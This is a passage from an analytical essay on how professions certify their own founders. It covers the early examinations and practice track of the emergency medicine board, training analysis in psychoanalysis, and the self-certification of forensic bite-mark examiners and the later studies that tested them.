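The ABMS approved that plan in September 1979, and emergency medicine became the 23rd recognised specialty. The boards for internal medicine, surgery, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, and psychiatry and neurology held seats on the new board. This gave people outside the field a partial check on the founders, since they could object if the board certified someone ignorant of, say, childbirth. ABEM became an ordinary primary board in 1989, and in 2005 it changed its bylaws so that only emergency physicians sat on it.

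### How the founders built the examination

Work on the examination began before the board existed. In late 1974, ACEP signed a contract with an office at Michigan State University that specialised in medical education, according to Mitchell's *Evaluation Through Television* (1979). The university supplied experts in writing and analysing tests, and ACEP supplied experts in emergency medicine. The fullest account is Steven Downing's doctoral dissertation, *An Analysis of the Effects of Different Multiple-Choice Item Selection Strategies* (1979). Downing had worked on the project for more than four years.

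1. A college task force agreed on a six-page list of the skills an emergency physician needs and the medical conditions he or she must know about.
2. About 100 task force members marked each entry as essential to test, important, unimportant, or something to take for granted. Each of them also divided 100 points among 22 areas of emergency medicine. Their answers fixed how much of the examination each area would take up, from 13% for disorders of the heart and blood vessels down to 1% for disorders of the skin.
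3. Nearly 100 leading emergency physicians spent about a year writing a detailed sheet on each entry, with the typical signs, the problems of diagnosis and treatment, the mistakes doctors commonly make, and references.
4. Five task forces wrote questions from these sheets to a quota, after workshops on how to write a good question. They produced 372 ordinary multiple-choice questions and 136 that asked about a picture, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
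5. A second physician reviewed each question, the author revised it, a college committee checked its content and answer, and the testing specialists edited its form.
6. Physicians and educators together wrote 60 outlines of emergency cases. A task force from the new board ranked them, and the team turned 12 into oral simulations.

In each simulation the candidate sat across a table from an examiner, who played the patient and, when necessary, the nurse or a colleague. The candidate had to ask for everything. If she ordered a blood test, the examiner gave her the result when a real laboratory would have had it ready, and if she gave the wrong drug, the patient got worse. A printed board listed the examiner's reply to each action, so that every candidate met the same case. The candidate had 15 minutes to treat one patient in eight of the simulations, and 30 minutes to treat three patients at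 once in the other four.

The emergency physicians also departed from common practice by seeking a fixed passing standard based on what the work required. Most boards at the time used the spread of scores and failed roughly the lowest 15 to 20% of candidates, according to Downing. This may do little harm in an established specialty, but in a founding cohort it would have certified about four in five candidates regardless of how competent the group was. A fixed standard had a different problem, because the only people in a position to decide what the work required were the physicians who would need certificates themselves.

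### The first oral examiners

Twenty-four emergency physicians conducted the simulations when the team first tried out the whole examination in October 1977. None of them was certified in emergency medicine, because the board didn't issue its first certificates until 1980. The examiners at the board's first official oral examination, in Chicago that year, must also have lacked certification in the field.

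Instead of a certificate, the 24 examiners had about ten hours of training. Lindenfeld (1979) reports in *A Comparison of Physician, Resident, and Student Performance* that they studied the cases they would give, watched a film of a simulation and practiced one on each other. Then they rated videotaped candidates, heard the rating form explained, and rated the tapes again to see whether their marks had become more consistent. No examiner gave a case that he or she had helped write.

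In about a quarter of the sessions, a second examiner sat in and marked the candidate independently. Agreement between the two averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Downing cites an older study of an oral board examination that found only 0.50. The structure and the training therefore seem to have made a candidate's mark depend less on which examiner he drew.

As with Goldman's guru and his followers, though, this agreement is weak evidence, because all 24 had just learned the same standard from the same teachers. Examiners' marks also depended on whether they rated alone or in a group. Mitchell, a graduate assistant on the project, had a group of examiners rate recorded candidates on television, and their marks were stricter than the live ones. After a follow-up experiment showed the group effect, he concluded that it probably accounted for much of the gap.

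### The field test of October 1977

The trial took place at a hotel in Lansing, Michigan, with a federal research grant. Ninety-four people took the whole examination, which came to about 22 hours of testing each. They belonged to four groups:

- 22 physicians who had finished an emergency medicine residency and then practised for at least a year;
- 14 physicians with no such residency who qualified through five years of continuous emergency practice;
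- 36 residents starting the second of three years of training in emergency medicine;
- 22 medical students starting their fourth year.

ACEP asked its state chapters to nominate physicians whom they personally knew to give very competent care. The board checked the nominees' credentials, which left 151 names, and the team drew the two groups of physicians from these at random. Of the 151, 119 had qualified by practice and 32 by residency, roughly the same proportions as in the college's membership, but the team drew more of the residency graduates because it believed they were "more clearly certifiable". The directors of all 24 residency programmes in the country ranked their second-year residents, and the team sampled from the top, middle and bottom of each list. It planned to choose the students at random too, but so many had conflicting hospital duties that it used paid volunteers instead.

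The examiners did not know which group a candidate belonged to, but they may sometimes have guessed, since a medical student in his twenties usually looks younger than a physician with years of practice.

Lindenfeld analysed the written questions and four of the oral cases on two subjects (heart and lung problems, and injuries). She combined the two kinds of physician into one group of 36. The last column of the table shows the correlation between candidates' written scores and their oral ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

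| Group | People | Average written score | Average oral rating | Correlation of written and oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 36 | 108.8 | 69.8 | 0.25 |
| Second-year residents | 36 | 102.2 | 66.8 | 0.30 |
| Fourth-year students | 22 | 81.9 | 41.2 | 0.45 |

The three groups' written scores differed from one another by more than chance would readily explain. In the oral ratings, the students were far behind, but the physicians' lead over the residents was small enough to be due to chance. The residents did slightly better than the physicians on the heart and lung cases, at 36.0 against 35.8.

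Across all 94 people, the correlation between written and oral scores was 0.67, much higher than in any single group. Most of that came from the students, who scored low on both parts. Among the physicians, the only people who could have applied for a certificate, written scores were weak predictors of oral scores. This may be partly because the physicians were fairly similar, as Lindenfeld points out, and a narrow spread of scores lowers a correlation. Jack Maatsch, who directed the project, thought that both parts measured one general competence.

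Downing examined the written part more closely. After dropping poorly performing questions, the team had 364 left of the original 508. He selected the 91 whose results best matched the oral ratings. On these, the residency graduates averaged 80.2 correct answers, the residents 70.8 and the students 42.6. A formula that used these questions and another 91, chosen for medium difficulty, classified 81% of the people correctly. Calling everyone a resident would have been right 45% of the time. The formula classified 21 of the 22 students correctly, but it put 7 of the 22 residency graduates among the residents.

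These figures make the examination look somewhat better than it was, because Downing chose the 91 questions using the same people's oral ratings. He knew this, and had kept the 14 practice-qualified physicians out of the main analysis partly so that he could try the questions on them afterwards. Scores on the chosen questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the oral ratings among the other 80 people, but only 0.46 among the 14. Some drop was to be expected in such a small group made up entirely of doctors.

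He also found that none of the four sets of questions he tried distinguished the 14 physicians from the second-year residents. The physicians each had five years in emergency departments and a recommendation from colleagues, yet on two of the sets they averaged slightly lower than the residents, who had finished one year of residency.

### What the comparison can and cannot validate

If the students had scored as well as the physicians, the team would have had to discard the examination. But almost any examination on hospital medicine would separate doctors from students. Distinguishing the physicians from the residents was harder. On that comparison, the written part did fairly well with the residency graduates, but the oral part, on Lindenfeld's four cases, did not clearly succeed.

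A certifier in 1980 had to tell good practitioners from poor ones among people who had all been doing the job for years. But the college had deliberately invited only practitioners with a good reputation to the field test, so the test gives little idea of how many poor ones would have passed.

ACEP chapters vouched for the physicians in the groups, residency directors ranked the residents, and ACEP members had written the questions. A high score therefore showed that a candidate knew what the field's leaders thought a good emergency physician should know. If every residency had taught a treatment that harmed patients, residency graduates would have given the approved answer more often than students, and the question would have looked like one of the best in the examination.

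The result for the 14 practice-qualified physicians shows most clearly the limit of comparing known groups. Perhaps physicians learn less from five years of practice than from a year or so of residency, and the examination detected the difference. Or perhaps practice teaches things the examination missed, such as how to run a crowded department at night, while residents had the advantage of having studied recently. A known-groups comparison assumes that one group is better and checks the examination against that assumption, so when a result contradicts the assumption, the comparison cannot show whether the examination or the assumption is wrong. The sample was too small to settle much, but Downing notes that an earlier analysis of the same trial had also failed to distinguish these physicians from the residents.

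Further evidence had to come from patient care. Downing reviewed the research on other boards, and the findings were discouraging. In a study begun in the 1950s, specialists reviewed the records of 406 hospital admissions of Teamsters union members in the New York area. They found that the quality of care had little to do with whether the doctor was board-certified and more to do with whether the hospital was a teaching hospital. A large study in Hawaii of how doctors managed 20 common conditions also found almost no advantage for certified specialists. A reanalysis of its data found no difference between doctors who had passed their board's examination and those who were only eligible to take it, though both groups did much better than self-declared specialists. These studies suggest that residency training benefited patients, but that the examination afterward added little measurable benefit.

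Michigan State researchers later tried to fill this gap for emergency medicine. They questioned physicians about the charts of their own patients and concluded that the results, along with scores on the second part of the board's examination, predicted the quality of care. This was much closer to an outside check than the field test. But Michigan State had built the examination it was judging, and doctors' accounts of their cases may differ from what happened to the patients.

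### The practice track

Emergency medicine had to do something about the thousands of hours its members had already worked. Its answer was a practice track, which is a route by which a doctor can take a board's examination on the strength of clinical experience, without a residency in the field. According to Melanson and colleagues, an applicant to ABEM had to have:

- practised or taught emergency medicine for at least 60 months;
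- done at least 7,000 hours of it;
- fitted 2,800 of those hours into a single period of 24 months;
- taken 50 hours of approved continuing education for each full year in practice after 1973.

Seven thousand hours over five years comes to about 27 a week, so the rule let in doctors who worked less than full time but kept out those who only covered occasional night shifts. The board could also credit up to two years of residency in another specialty towards the total.

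This grandfathering was stricter than New York's waiver for accountants, because emergency physicians on the practice track skipped the residency but still had to pass the examination. Requiring a residency would have been hard in the late 1970s, when there were only 24 programmes and most of the doctors running emergency departments had started work before they could have attended one. Judging by the college's nominations, nearly four in five of its eligible members depended on the practice track, so the founding cohort would have been much smaller without it.

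The track closed in 1988. Applicants had to have met every requirement by then, although the board accepted their paperwork until 1990. A doctor who took up emergency work in 1985, with no credit from another residency, could not reach 60 months in time and would have had to go back and train as a resident. In 1989 the board opened another route, for certified internists who taught emergency medicine at certain teaching hospitals. That route closed in June 1995, when the first residents graduated from new programmes that combined the two specialties. Since then, every applicant has needed a residency that includes emergency medicine.

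There was a reasonable argument for closing the practice track. By the late 1980s young doctors could train in emergency medicine, and the studies Downing had reviewed suggested that formal training improved care. But closing the track also benefited doctors already certified through it, because hospitals that insisted on certified emergency physicians now had fewer to choose from and could expect to pay them more.

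In 1990 Gregory Daniel, a physician who had practised emergency medicine without completing a residency in it, sued the American Board of Emergency Medicine in federal court in New York, and many others in his position joined him. In *Daniel v. American Board of Emergency Medicine*, they argued that the board, an organisation of residency directors and a number of hospitals had broken antitrust law by closing the practice track to keep certified physicians scarce and well paid.

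The case went on for 15 years, and in 2005 the federal appeals court upheld its dismissal. Antitrust law protects competition, and the court reasoned that the plaintiffs were the wrong people to bring the claim because they wanted to share in the higher pay of certified physicians, not bring it down. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the board had closed the track for good reasons, or whether residency graduates treated patients any better than Daniel did.

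### How other boards treated their founders

To find out whether emergency medicine had been unusual, Melanson and colleagues telephoned all 24 boards that the ABMS then recognised and asked each whether it had ever let doctors take its examination on clinical experience alone. Fourteen had, eight had not, and pathology and plastic surgery were unsure. Plastic surgery had lost some of its early records.

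All of these tracks had a limit, usually a closing date. The 12 with a closing date lasted from 3 years to 27, the longest being neurosurgery's. The average was 9.8 years and the median 7.5, so emergency medicine's 9 years were ordinary. No board reported reopening a closed track. Only preventive medicine still had an open track, limited to doctors who had graduated from medical school before 1984.

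The three authors worked for an emergency medicine residency, which had an obvious interest in the finding that closing the track was normal. The dates are probably still right, since the boards supplied them and had a chance to correct them. The count of eight boards without a track is less certain, because the authors recorded a board as having had none if it knew of none. Several of those eight boards date from the 1930s, and the staff who answered the telephone sixty years later may not have known how the first members got in. The count of fourteen boards with a track is therefore better read as a minimum.

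The family practice board dates from 1969, and the survey shows that from 1970 to 1978 it had a practice track like the others, so doctors already in general practice could apply without a residency. The survey therefore does not support the claim, sometimes made, that the board refused to grandfather anybody. The board is also said to have made its own founders sit the examination, and it may well be that nobody could skip it. That would set family practice apart from New York's accountants, but not from emergency medicine, whose practice track also led to an examination. A founder who sits his own board's first examination is still answering questions that he or his colleagues wrote.

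## Training analysis and the first psychoanalysts

Before treating patients independently, a trainee psychoanalyst had to undergo analysis himself, called a training analysis, with an analyst whom the training institute recognised. Psychoanalysts trusted this experience, whereas emergency physicians used an examination and at least checked that it could tell doctors from students before relying on it.

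Psychoanalysis is the talking treatment that Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, developed in the 1890s. In sessions usually held several times a week, the patient says whatever comes to mind, and the analyst looks for wishes and conflicts the patient is unaware of. Freud thought that analysts had hidden conflicts too, which could distort their view of a patient. He wrote in 1910 that a patient cannot get further in self-knowledge than his analyst has. If that is right, an analyst's own analysis matters more than anything a written examination could show, but Freud, as the first analyst, had nobody to analyse him.

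### Freud and his circle

Freud analysed himself, and at first he expected his followers to do the same. In 1910 he wanted to reserve the name "psychoanalyst" for people who had learned the method in his circle and had made progress with their self-analysis. By 1912 he was recommending that anyone who wanted to analyse others first be analysed by an expert. He credited the idea to the Zurich school, meaning Carl Gustav Jung, then his heir apparent, and Jung's colleagues.

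Innamorati and Sarracino (2012), in *Training Analysis*, trace the origins of the requirement that analysts be analysed as part of their training, and find several legends in the usual account. After Freud fell out with Jung, he gave the credit for it to Hermann Nunberg, who had called for compulsory analysis of trainees at the 1918 congress in Budapest. Neither Freud nor Jung ever had a real training analysis, though they tried to analyse each other and soon gave up.

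It is also unclear who the first trainee was. Freud's biographer Ernest Jones said it was Max Eitingon, whom Freud analysed on evening walks around Vienna between 1907 and 1909. Freud's letters suggest that the walks lasted only a few weeks in the autumn of 1909. Innamorati and Sarracino suspect that neither Freud nor Eitingon thought of the walks as training at the time, and that the story grew after Eitingon wrote the profession's training rules.

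Some other early analyses were closer to recruitment. In 1908 Sándor Ferenczi, one of Freud's closest colleagues, told him he had offered analysis to two neurologists to win them over to psychoanalysis. The next year Jung analysed a Munich doctor for three days with the same aim. People who came away unconvinced were unlikely to become analysts, so the first analysts' agreement that analysis worked is weak evidence that it did.

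Freud tried to set up a body that could certify others. According to *Psychoanalytic Training* (2026), an article by two training analysts who have worked on international training standards for decades, he founded the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) so that someone had the authority to declare what was and was not psychoanalysis. He hoped to give that authority to Jung, who broke with him a few years later.

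### Berlin and the rules of 1925

Karl Abraham and Eitingon founded an institute in Berlin in 1920, and it needed a training analyst. Freud suggested Hanns Sachs, who had just spent two years in a Swiss sanatorium with tuberculosis, according to a biographical account in the archive of GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. Sachs's first candidate was Franz Alexander, who later founded the psychoanalytic institute in Chicago.

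Sachs, the first training analyst at the institute that others copied, got the post on Freud's recommendation. In 1910 Ferenczi had been amazed that Sachs understood analysis so well without having been analysed. If that was still true when Sachs took the post a decade later, he had not met the requirement he was appointed to enforce.

Eitingon presented the Berlin system to the IPA's congress at Bad Homburg in 1925. Candidates would have a training analysis, attend theory seminars, and treat patients under an experienced analyst's supervision. Eitingon reported that candidates in Vienna and London were training this way by 1927. The IPA made the model its binding standard, according to *Lehrinstitut der Wiener Psychoanalytischen Vereinigung 1925-1938*, psyalpha's history of the Vienna institute. Tardits writes in *The Berlin Model* that Eitingon conceded the organisation followed "the Prussian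 model".

The training analysis was still fairly short. In 1928 Ferenczi said in Madrid that a candidate would have to spend two or three years in Berlin, Vienna or London, with an hour of analysis a day for the first half of the stay. That is 18 months of analysis at most, at a time when patients' analyses often lasted six to twelve months. After Freud's death, influential analysts such as Ernst Kris and Michael Balint argued that future analysts needed a more thorough analysis than patients did. *Beyond the Medical Model*, an American analyst's recollection of his own training, gives the later requirement as four or five sessions a week for at least three years. At four sessions a week and forty weeks a year, this comes to at least 480 sessions, which the candidate normally paid for.

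Freud wrote in 1937 that a training analysis could only be short and incomplete, and that its main purpose was to let the teacher judge whether the candidate should continue training. By that account it was partly an examination, with one examiner and no written record for anyone else to assess.

### Certification by descent

Under the Berlin system, an institute chose which of its analysts could analyse candidates, and everyone it trained went through analysis with one of them. Each new analyst therefore belonged to a line of analysts that went back to Freud or someone he trusted. *Freud Names of the Analysts*, a compiled list, shows these lines by naming analysts and, under each, people that analyst had analysed.

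Early analysts had not followed the rules that their successors had to follow. *Anonymity, Neutrality, and Confidentiality in the Actual Methods of Sigmund Freud*, a review of 43 of his cases, notes that Freud analysed his friends Eitingon and Ferenczi and his daughter Anna, against his own recommendations. Sachs, who had analysed more trainees than almost anyone, compared the training analysis to the trial period that churches require of future monks and priests.

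Goldman's chain of trust from proven experts to their trainees has to start with experts whose ability outsiders can check. But the evidence that Freud could cure people came largely from his own case histories, so a patient who doubted him had no more reason to trust an analyst trained four generations later.

Even while he was alive, Freud could not settle every question on his own authority. He opposed a rule that American analysts must be medical doctors, but gave way when Abraham Brill, a leading New York analyst, threatened to take the Americans out of the IPA. As a result, whether a lawyer or a teacher could count as a competent analyst came to depend on the country.

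### Criticism from inside the profession

For decades institutes published almost nothing about how they chose candidates and passed the criteria on by word of mouth. According to Innamorati and Sarracino, a review from the 1960s found that hardly anyone had tried to describe a good candidate or to say how thorough a training analysis should be. Forty years later another reviewer still found "remarkably little" on the subject, and the British analyst David Tuckett was still having to argue for openness. Some training analysts worried about candidates who seemed too normal, since normality might conceal a deep neurosis, and a candidate could hardly disprove this by behaving normally.

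*Psychoanalytic Training* objects that anyone appointed as a training analyst could analyse candidates, teach and help to run the institute, although these tasks call for different abilities. Training analysts' known mistakes include Helene Deutsch's decision to fail her candidate Margaret Mahler, who went on to become one of the best-known analysts of child development.

Edward Glover, a British analyst, made the most damaging criticism. Analysts use the word "resistance" for a patient's unconscious opposition to what the analysis is uncovering. A candidate who thinks his training analyst's interpretation is wrong will seem to be resisting, and his career depends on that analyst judging that he has overcome it. Glover concluded that there was "a tendency inherent in the training situation to perpetuate error". He thought longer analyses made this worse, so the reforms of Kris and Balint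 would have increased the harm.

Glover's candidate is in much the same position as the follower of Goldman's guru. If a thousand analysts trained this way accepted a theory, their agreement would be no better evidence for it than the opinion of the person who trained the first of them.

Anna Freud expressed doubts about the training analysis in 1938, but her essay circulated little until a milder English version came out thirty years later. Kernberg, an American analyst who later became president of the IPA, wrote a satirical essay called "Thirty Methods to Destroy the Creativity of Psychoanalytic Candidates". Fayek (2017) quotes a 2016 passage in which Kernberg blamed the training analysis for much of the "educational stagnation" in the field. Fayek, also an analyst, thinks his colleagues were attached to the system because it suited a closed community. Training analysts also had money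 at stake, since candidates are among the few people still willing to attend analysis four or five times a week.

The other complaint is that analysts cannot agree on what competent work looks like. *Psychoanalytic Training* reports that institutes require anywhere from 285 to 1,280 hours of supervised analysis, and questions whether they are all training people for the same profession. It describes a supervisor who tells a candidate that something he said to a patient was unwise. The candidate replies that another respected analyst, perhaps another of his supervisors, would have approved. Without a shared standard, many institutes find it almost impossible to fail anyone, and the article points out that their approval therefore means little.

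The system rewarded conformity but still produced much disagreement, probably because candidates conformed to their own teachers, who disagreed with one another. Passing a doctrine from teacher to student can keep it steady within one lineage for generations, but it does nothing to reconcile different lineages. For that, analysts would need some result that they all accepted as a test. *A Parapraxis for Our Times* (2026) warns that analysts now find it difficult even to know how far their own work differs from their colleagues'.

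### Replies and reforms

Defenders say that a training analysis makes candidates better analysts, teaches them technique, helps them understand their supervised cases, strengthens their empathy and convinces them that the method works. Innamorati and Sarracino accept that learning technique this way made sense before 1912, because no text yet described it, but they think that supervision and a large technical literature now teach it better. They also object that personal conviction doesn't prove that a treatment works, and that defenders need to show, not just assert, that a training analysis makes better analysts.

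The case for some personal therapy is stronger. *Personal psychedelic experience of psychedelic therapists during training* discusses whether therapists should try the drugs they use in treatment. It also sets out the parallel argument that therapists who have been patients know what therapy is like and may be quicker to notice when their own feelings are affecting their judgement. This is plausible, but a trainee could get both benefits from a therapist with no connection to the institute and no say in the trainee's career.

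The 1960s reviewer proposed roughly that, but institutes ignored the proposal for a long time. Some have since stopped asking the training analyst for a report on the candidate, although an influential analyst can still sway colleagues informally. French and Uruguayan institutes went further. Their candidates must have an analysis, but any analyst may conduct it, and the institute neither controls nor evaluates it. The IPA now recognises these two models alongside the Berlin one. *Psychoanalytic Training* suggests splitting the training analyst's job into three posts, one each for analysing candidates, supervising their cases and teaching theory, with separate qualifications for each.

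Separating the analysis from the assessment answers much of Glover's objection, because a candidate can then disagree with his analyst without risking his career. The institute must then judge him by his work with patients, which makes the lack of an agreed standard harder to ignore.

Some psychoanalytic bodies have begun to write their standards down. Poston and Bland (2020), in *Not Just Anything Goes*, say that psychoanalysis has lagged behind the rest of professional psychology in assessing trainees' competence, and list a 2005 model by Tuckett among the few attempts. The British Psychotherapy Foundation's *General Competency Framework* (2026) is meant to guide trainees and their assessors. The American Board of Psychoanalysis's *Core Competencies* covers theory and the assessment of patients, and allows candidates to show theoretical knowledge through clinical work without spelling the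 theory out. Candidates can now read the standards, but other analysts still judge whether they meet them.

### Does descent pick out better analysts?

Whether the treatment helps patients is a separate question from whether this training produces the best practitioners. Shedler concluded in *The Efficacy of Psychodynamic Psychotherapy* that psychodynamic therapy, which derives from psychoanalysis, has effects as large as those of other established therapies, and that patients keep their gains. His review is more than a decade old, and most psychodynamic therapy is shorter and less frequent than a full analysis. *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs* studied 584 patients, of whom 286 had psychodynamic therapy and only 16 had the longer psychoanalytic kind. One of the follow-up studies listed on the website of the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA)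 found that support from the therapist explained more of the improvement than its researchers had expected, even in psychoanalyses. The evidence is therefore reasonably good for the shorter forms and much thinner for the form that training analysts practise.

Innamorati and Sarracino found no serious attempt to measure how a training analysis affects a candidate's later patients. Surveys of satisfied graduates are weak evidence, since people who have paid for hundreds of hours have a reason to think the money was well spent. Some fully trained analysts have had sexual relations with patients, which the training analysis should have made less likely. But nobody has shown that therapists without an analysis break the rules any more or less often.

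Seniority is also an unreliable substitute for results. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites a study of more than 150 therapists and 6,500 patients in which the therapists became slightly less effective over the years. The study covered therapists in general, not analysts, but institutes that choose training analysts partly for their experience would need some reason to think analysts are different.

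Patients' results could be used to test an analyst's skill, but the test would be slow. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites estimates that differences between therapists account for about 5 to 9% of the variation in patients' results, although some studies found no difference. At 5%, patients of a therapist better than about five in six colleagues would end up only about 0.22 standard deviations (the square root of 0.05) better off than patients of an average therapist. By the usual formula, each therapist would need 19 finished patients before differences in their average results reflected skill as much as luck. An analyst who sees each patient four times a week for years could take a decade to finish that many.

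Comparing groups of therapists rather than individuals would require fewer patients from each therapist, and suitable groups already exist in related fields. *Counseling and Psychology Student Experiences of Personal Therapy* reports that the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy stopped requiring personal therapy in 2005, and that a 2013 review found half of courses still required it. Researchers could compare patients treated by graduates of courses that require personal therapy with patients treated by graduates of courses that don't. They would have to account for differences in who applies to each kind of course, but they would not have to agree on a definition of psychoanalysis or rely on training analysts to judge who is competent.

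## Bite-mark examiners, who certified themselves and were later tested

Forensic odontologists are dentists who work for the police and the courts. They identify bodies from dental records and estimate people's ages, and some also compare marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Like the psychoanalysts, bite-mark examiners decided among themselves who was competent. Bite-mark comparison is easier to test by experiment than psychoanalysis, and researchers eventually tested how well certified examiners could do it.

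Bite-mark examiners' opinions could decide a trial. In December 1987 a Texas jury convicted Steven Mark Chaney of murder despite nine alibi witnesses. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 15.07* (2016), two odontologists testified that a mark on the victim's forearm matched Chaney's teeth. One put the chance that someone else made it at "one to a million". A juror said afterwards that the bite mark had settled the matter. Chaney left prison in October 2015, after the odontologist who gave that figure retracted his testimony and the district attorney's office agreed that nothing supported it. In 2018 Texas's highest criminal court declared him innocent.

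### Five boards on federal money

A trial judge decides whether a witness may testify as an expert. According to the Forensic Sciences Foundation's *Forensic Sciences Certification Program* (1979), judges could not keep up with the science, so they might just ask whether the witness had testified as an expert before. If one judge admitted a witness by mistake, the next judge would then be more likely to admit the same witness. The Foundation worked with the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the profession's main society, and hoped that certificates would give judges a better basis for deciding. In a 1975 survey of 1,363 judges and trial lawyers, 74% called certification an important criterion for choosing expert witnesses.

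The Academy also wanted to keep control. Its president warned in February 1974 that if it didn't have its own certification programme, other agencies might impose their requirements on forensic scientists. A year later its committee urged it to start at once for the same reason. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were interested but had no money for the project. The federal Law Enforcement Assistance Administration gave $140,434 in 1976 and $171,836 in 1977, and a third grant followed. The government thus paid for the new boards, but unlike New York, which had reserved a title for its certified accountants, it did not reserve one for the people the boards certified.

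The toxicologists' board dates from 1975 and the American Board of Forensic Odontology from 1976. Psychiatrists, anthropologists and document examiners followed in 1977. According to *Forensic Sciences Certification Program* (Field and Albro, 1980), a planning committee of leading practitioners in each field worked out the requirements, and a board then put them into effect. The organisers collected endorsements from professional societies, partly so that nobody could accuse them of serving the interests of a few. But the committees behind these five boards did not ask a majority of their fields to approve the plans. The criminalists, who analyse physical evidence such as hairs, fibres and drugs, did consult their field, and they had no working certificate when the grants ended in 1980.

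For their first few years, the boards used grandfathering, certifying applicants on past work without written or oral tests. Field and Albro call this "essential to the initial acceptance" of the programmes. They also advised the boards to end it early, but only after working out their examination procedures.

The odontology board had certified 34 of its first 63 applicants by about October 1977, and 41 people by April 1979. By June 1980 it had received two more applications and certified nobody else.

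| Field | Applications by June 1980 | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 187 | 141 | 75% |
| Document examination | 159 | 126 | 79% |
| Psychiatry | 196 | 70 | 36% |
| Odontology | 67 | 41 | 61% |
| Anthropology | 29 | 25 | 86% |

Some of the other applications were probably still waiting for a decision, but the odontologists evidently didn't certify everyone who applied. The figures can't show whether they picked the right people. Past work counts as a track record only if somebody knows which of the applicant's opinions were correct. In many bite-mark cases, the only check on the dentist's opinion was the jury's verdict, which that opinion had helped to produce.

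The five boards ran what Field and Albro call field tests, which tried out the boards' own procedures, such as how to process applications and when to recertify people. These tests had little in common with the emergency physicians' trial in Lansing. At first, mock boards assessed fictitious applicants. After "two dismal attempts", the boards switched to real applicants, whose true competence nobody knew.

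The Foundation openly listed higher earnings among the advantages of certification. It said people might assume, "rightly or wrongly", that certified practitioners were more competent than others.

### An accreditor whose members were the boards

By the 1990s forensic science had many certifying boards. A committee of the Academy reported in 1995 that their standards varied widely, according to the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board's own history. The Academy used a federal grant to set up the Accreditation Board to accredit the certifiers, and the Accreditation Board became an independent corporation in June 2000.

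Its first president was Graham Jones, a certified toxicologist. Jones (2001), in *Forensic Accreditation Board*, explains how it chose its directors. Nine certifying boards, including the odontologists', each received one seat, and each board's director had to hold its certificate. To qualify, a board needed an examination, a credentialing process, periodic recertification and a code of ethics. Up to five more directors served at large, and the first of these were the people who had incorporated the body. Under the bylaws, the president also appointed one public director, who did not need to know anything about forensic science.

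Jones admitted that the new body still had to work out how to tell whether a board's examination was any good, which is the question a juror would most want it to answer.

The founders had considered having the forensic boards apply instead to the National Commission of Certifying Agencies, an existing American organisation that accredits certifiers in many occupations. According to the accreditor's history, this would have been objective, but forensic scientists would have been "unwisely delegating" their oversight to outsiders. The history also says that small and unusual fields need an accreditor that understands them. That is a fair point, and experienced auditors do most of the PCAOB's inspections for much the same reason. But outsiders control the PCAOB, whereas the people in charge of the forensic accreditor came from the boards it inspected.

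In *The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (FSAB)*, Khey and Bunch, the board's president and a past president, describe its approach as "for us, by us". In the same article they call the board a disinterested and neutral outside body, which is hard to reconcile with the first description.

The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board approved the odontology board in March 2008, and according to its *Conformity Assessment Bodies*, the current certificate runs from 2023 to 2028. The accreditor's standards deal only with how a board assesses people's knowledge and skills, and it urges everyone to investigate any certifying board for themselves (Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board, 2022). A board could therefore meet the standards by carefully examining its candidates in a method that doesn't work.

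A paper published by the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a certifying body needs an accreditor that itself follows the international standard for accreditors, and that forensic science had no such accreditor. The Texas commission thought the odontology board was unlikely to pass an assessment under the international standard for certifying bodies any time soon. Khey and Bunch reply that the existing accreditor has aligned its requirements with the standard for certifying bodies and is preparing to declare that it meets the standard for accreditors.

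### Could certified examiners agree that a mark was a bite?

Before comparing a mark with anyone's teeth, an examiner has to decide whether it is a human bite. In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) tested whether certified odontologists could agree on this. Iain Pretty was a dental researcher in Manchester, and Adam Freeman was certified by the board, which supported the study.

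Freeman and Pretty chose 100 of 250 cases submitted by certified odontologists, to cover different parts of the body and different qualities of evidence. The examiners worked online and anonymously, and for each case they saw only an overall photograph and a close-up with a scale. They first judged whether the photographs were good enough to support any opinion. If so, they used the board's own decision tree to classify the mark as a bite mark, suggestive of a bite mark, or not a bite mark. If they called it a bite mark, they also said whether they could make out the dental arches and individual teeth.

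Freeman and Pretty contacted 103 certified odontologists. According to their abstract, 39 finished all 100 cases. The Texas commission, which heard them present the results, gives the number as 38, plus six who did part of the work. On average, these odontologists had been active for almost 20 years, had handled about 19 cases in the last five years, and had testified twice in that time.

The 38 examiners agreed unanimously on 4 of the 100 cases and reached 90% agreement on 8. The first figure is only weak evidence of poor agreement, because if each examiner independently gave the usual answer 92% of the time, all 38 would agree in only about 4 cases in 100. But on the same assumption, at least 90% of them would agree in about 64 cases, so the second figure is much stronger evidence of poor agreement.

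The study measured only agreement among examiners, because there was no independent record of which marks were bites and which were other patterned injuries. Even a layperson can use disagreement to limit how accurate the group could be. If 20 examiners call a mark a bite and 18 say it isn't, at least 18 are wrong. Agreement wouldn't show that the examiners were right, because all 38 could make the same mistake.

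Some odontologists objected that judging photographs online was unrealistic, and an examiner at a mortuary does see more than a pair of pictures. Freeman and Pretty thought that the middle answer, "suggestive", had lowered agreement and that a yes-or-no choice would raise it. That is likely, though they did not know which way the "suggestive" votes would go. In material it gave the commission, the board maintained that experts agree when the evidence is good. But examiners in the study first had to decide whether the evidence was good, and they have to decide that in real cases too.

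The commission was also troubled by how long the results took to be published, which it attributed to political and organisational pressures inside the board. A certifier has an obvious reason to delay results that its members' standing depends on.

### Experiments with known biters

Other researchers had made the bites themselves, so they knew whose teeth had left the marks. The board's submission to the Texas commission lists many of these experiments, with a short comment on each.

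In 1975 the British dentist David Whittaker found that examiners could readily match teeth to bites in wax but did worse on pig skin, where the best accuracy was 76%. In a 2010 study using live pigs, Avon and colleagues reported that inexperienced examiners did as well as board-certified ones. If that result is typical, a court could not infer from a certificate that an examiner was better at this task.

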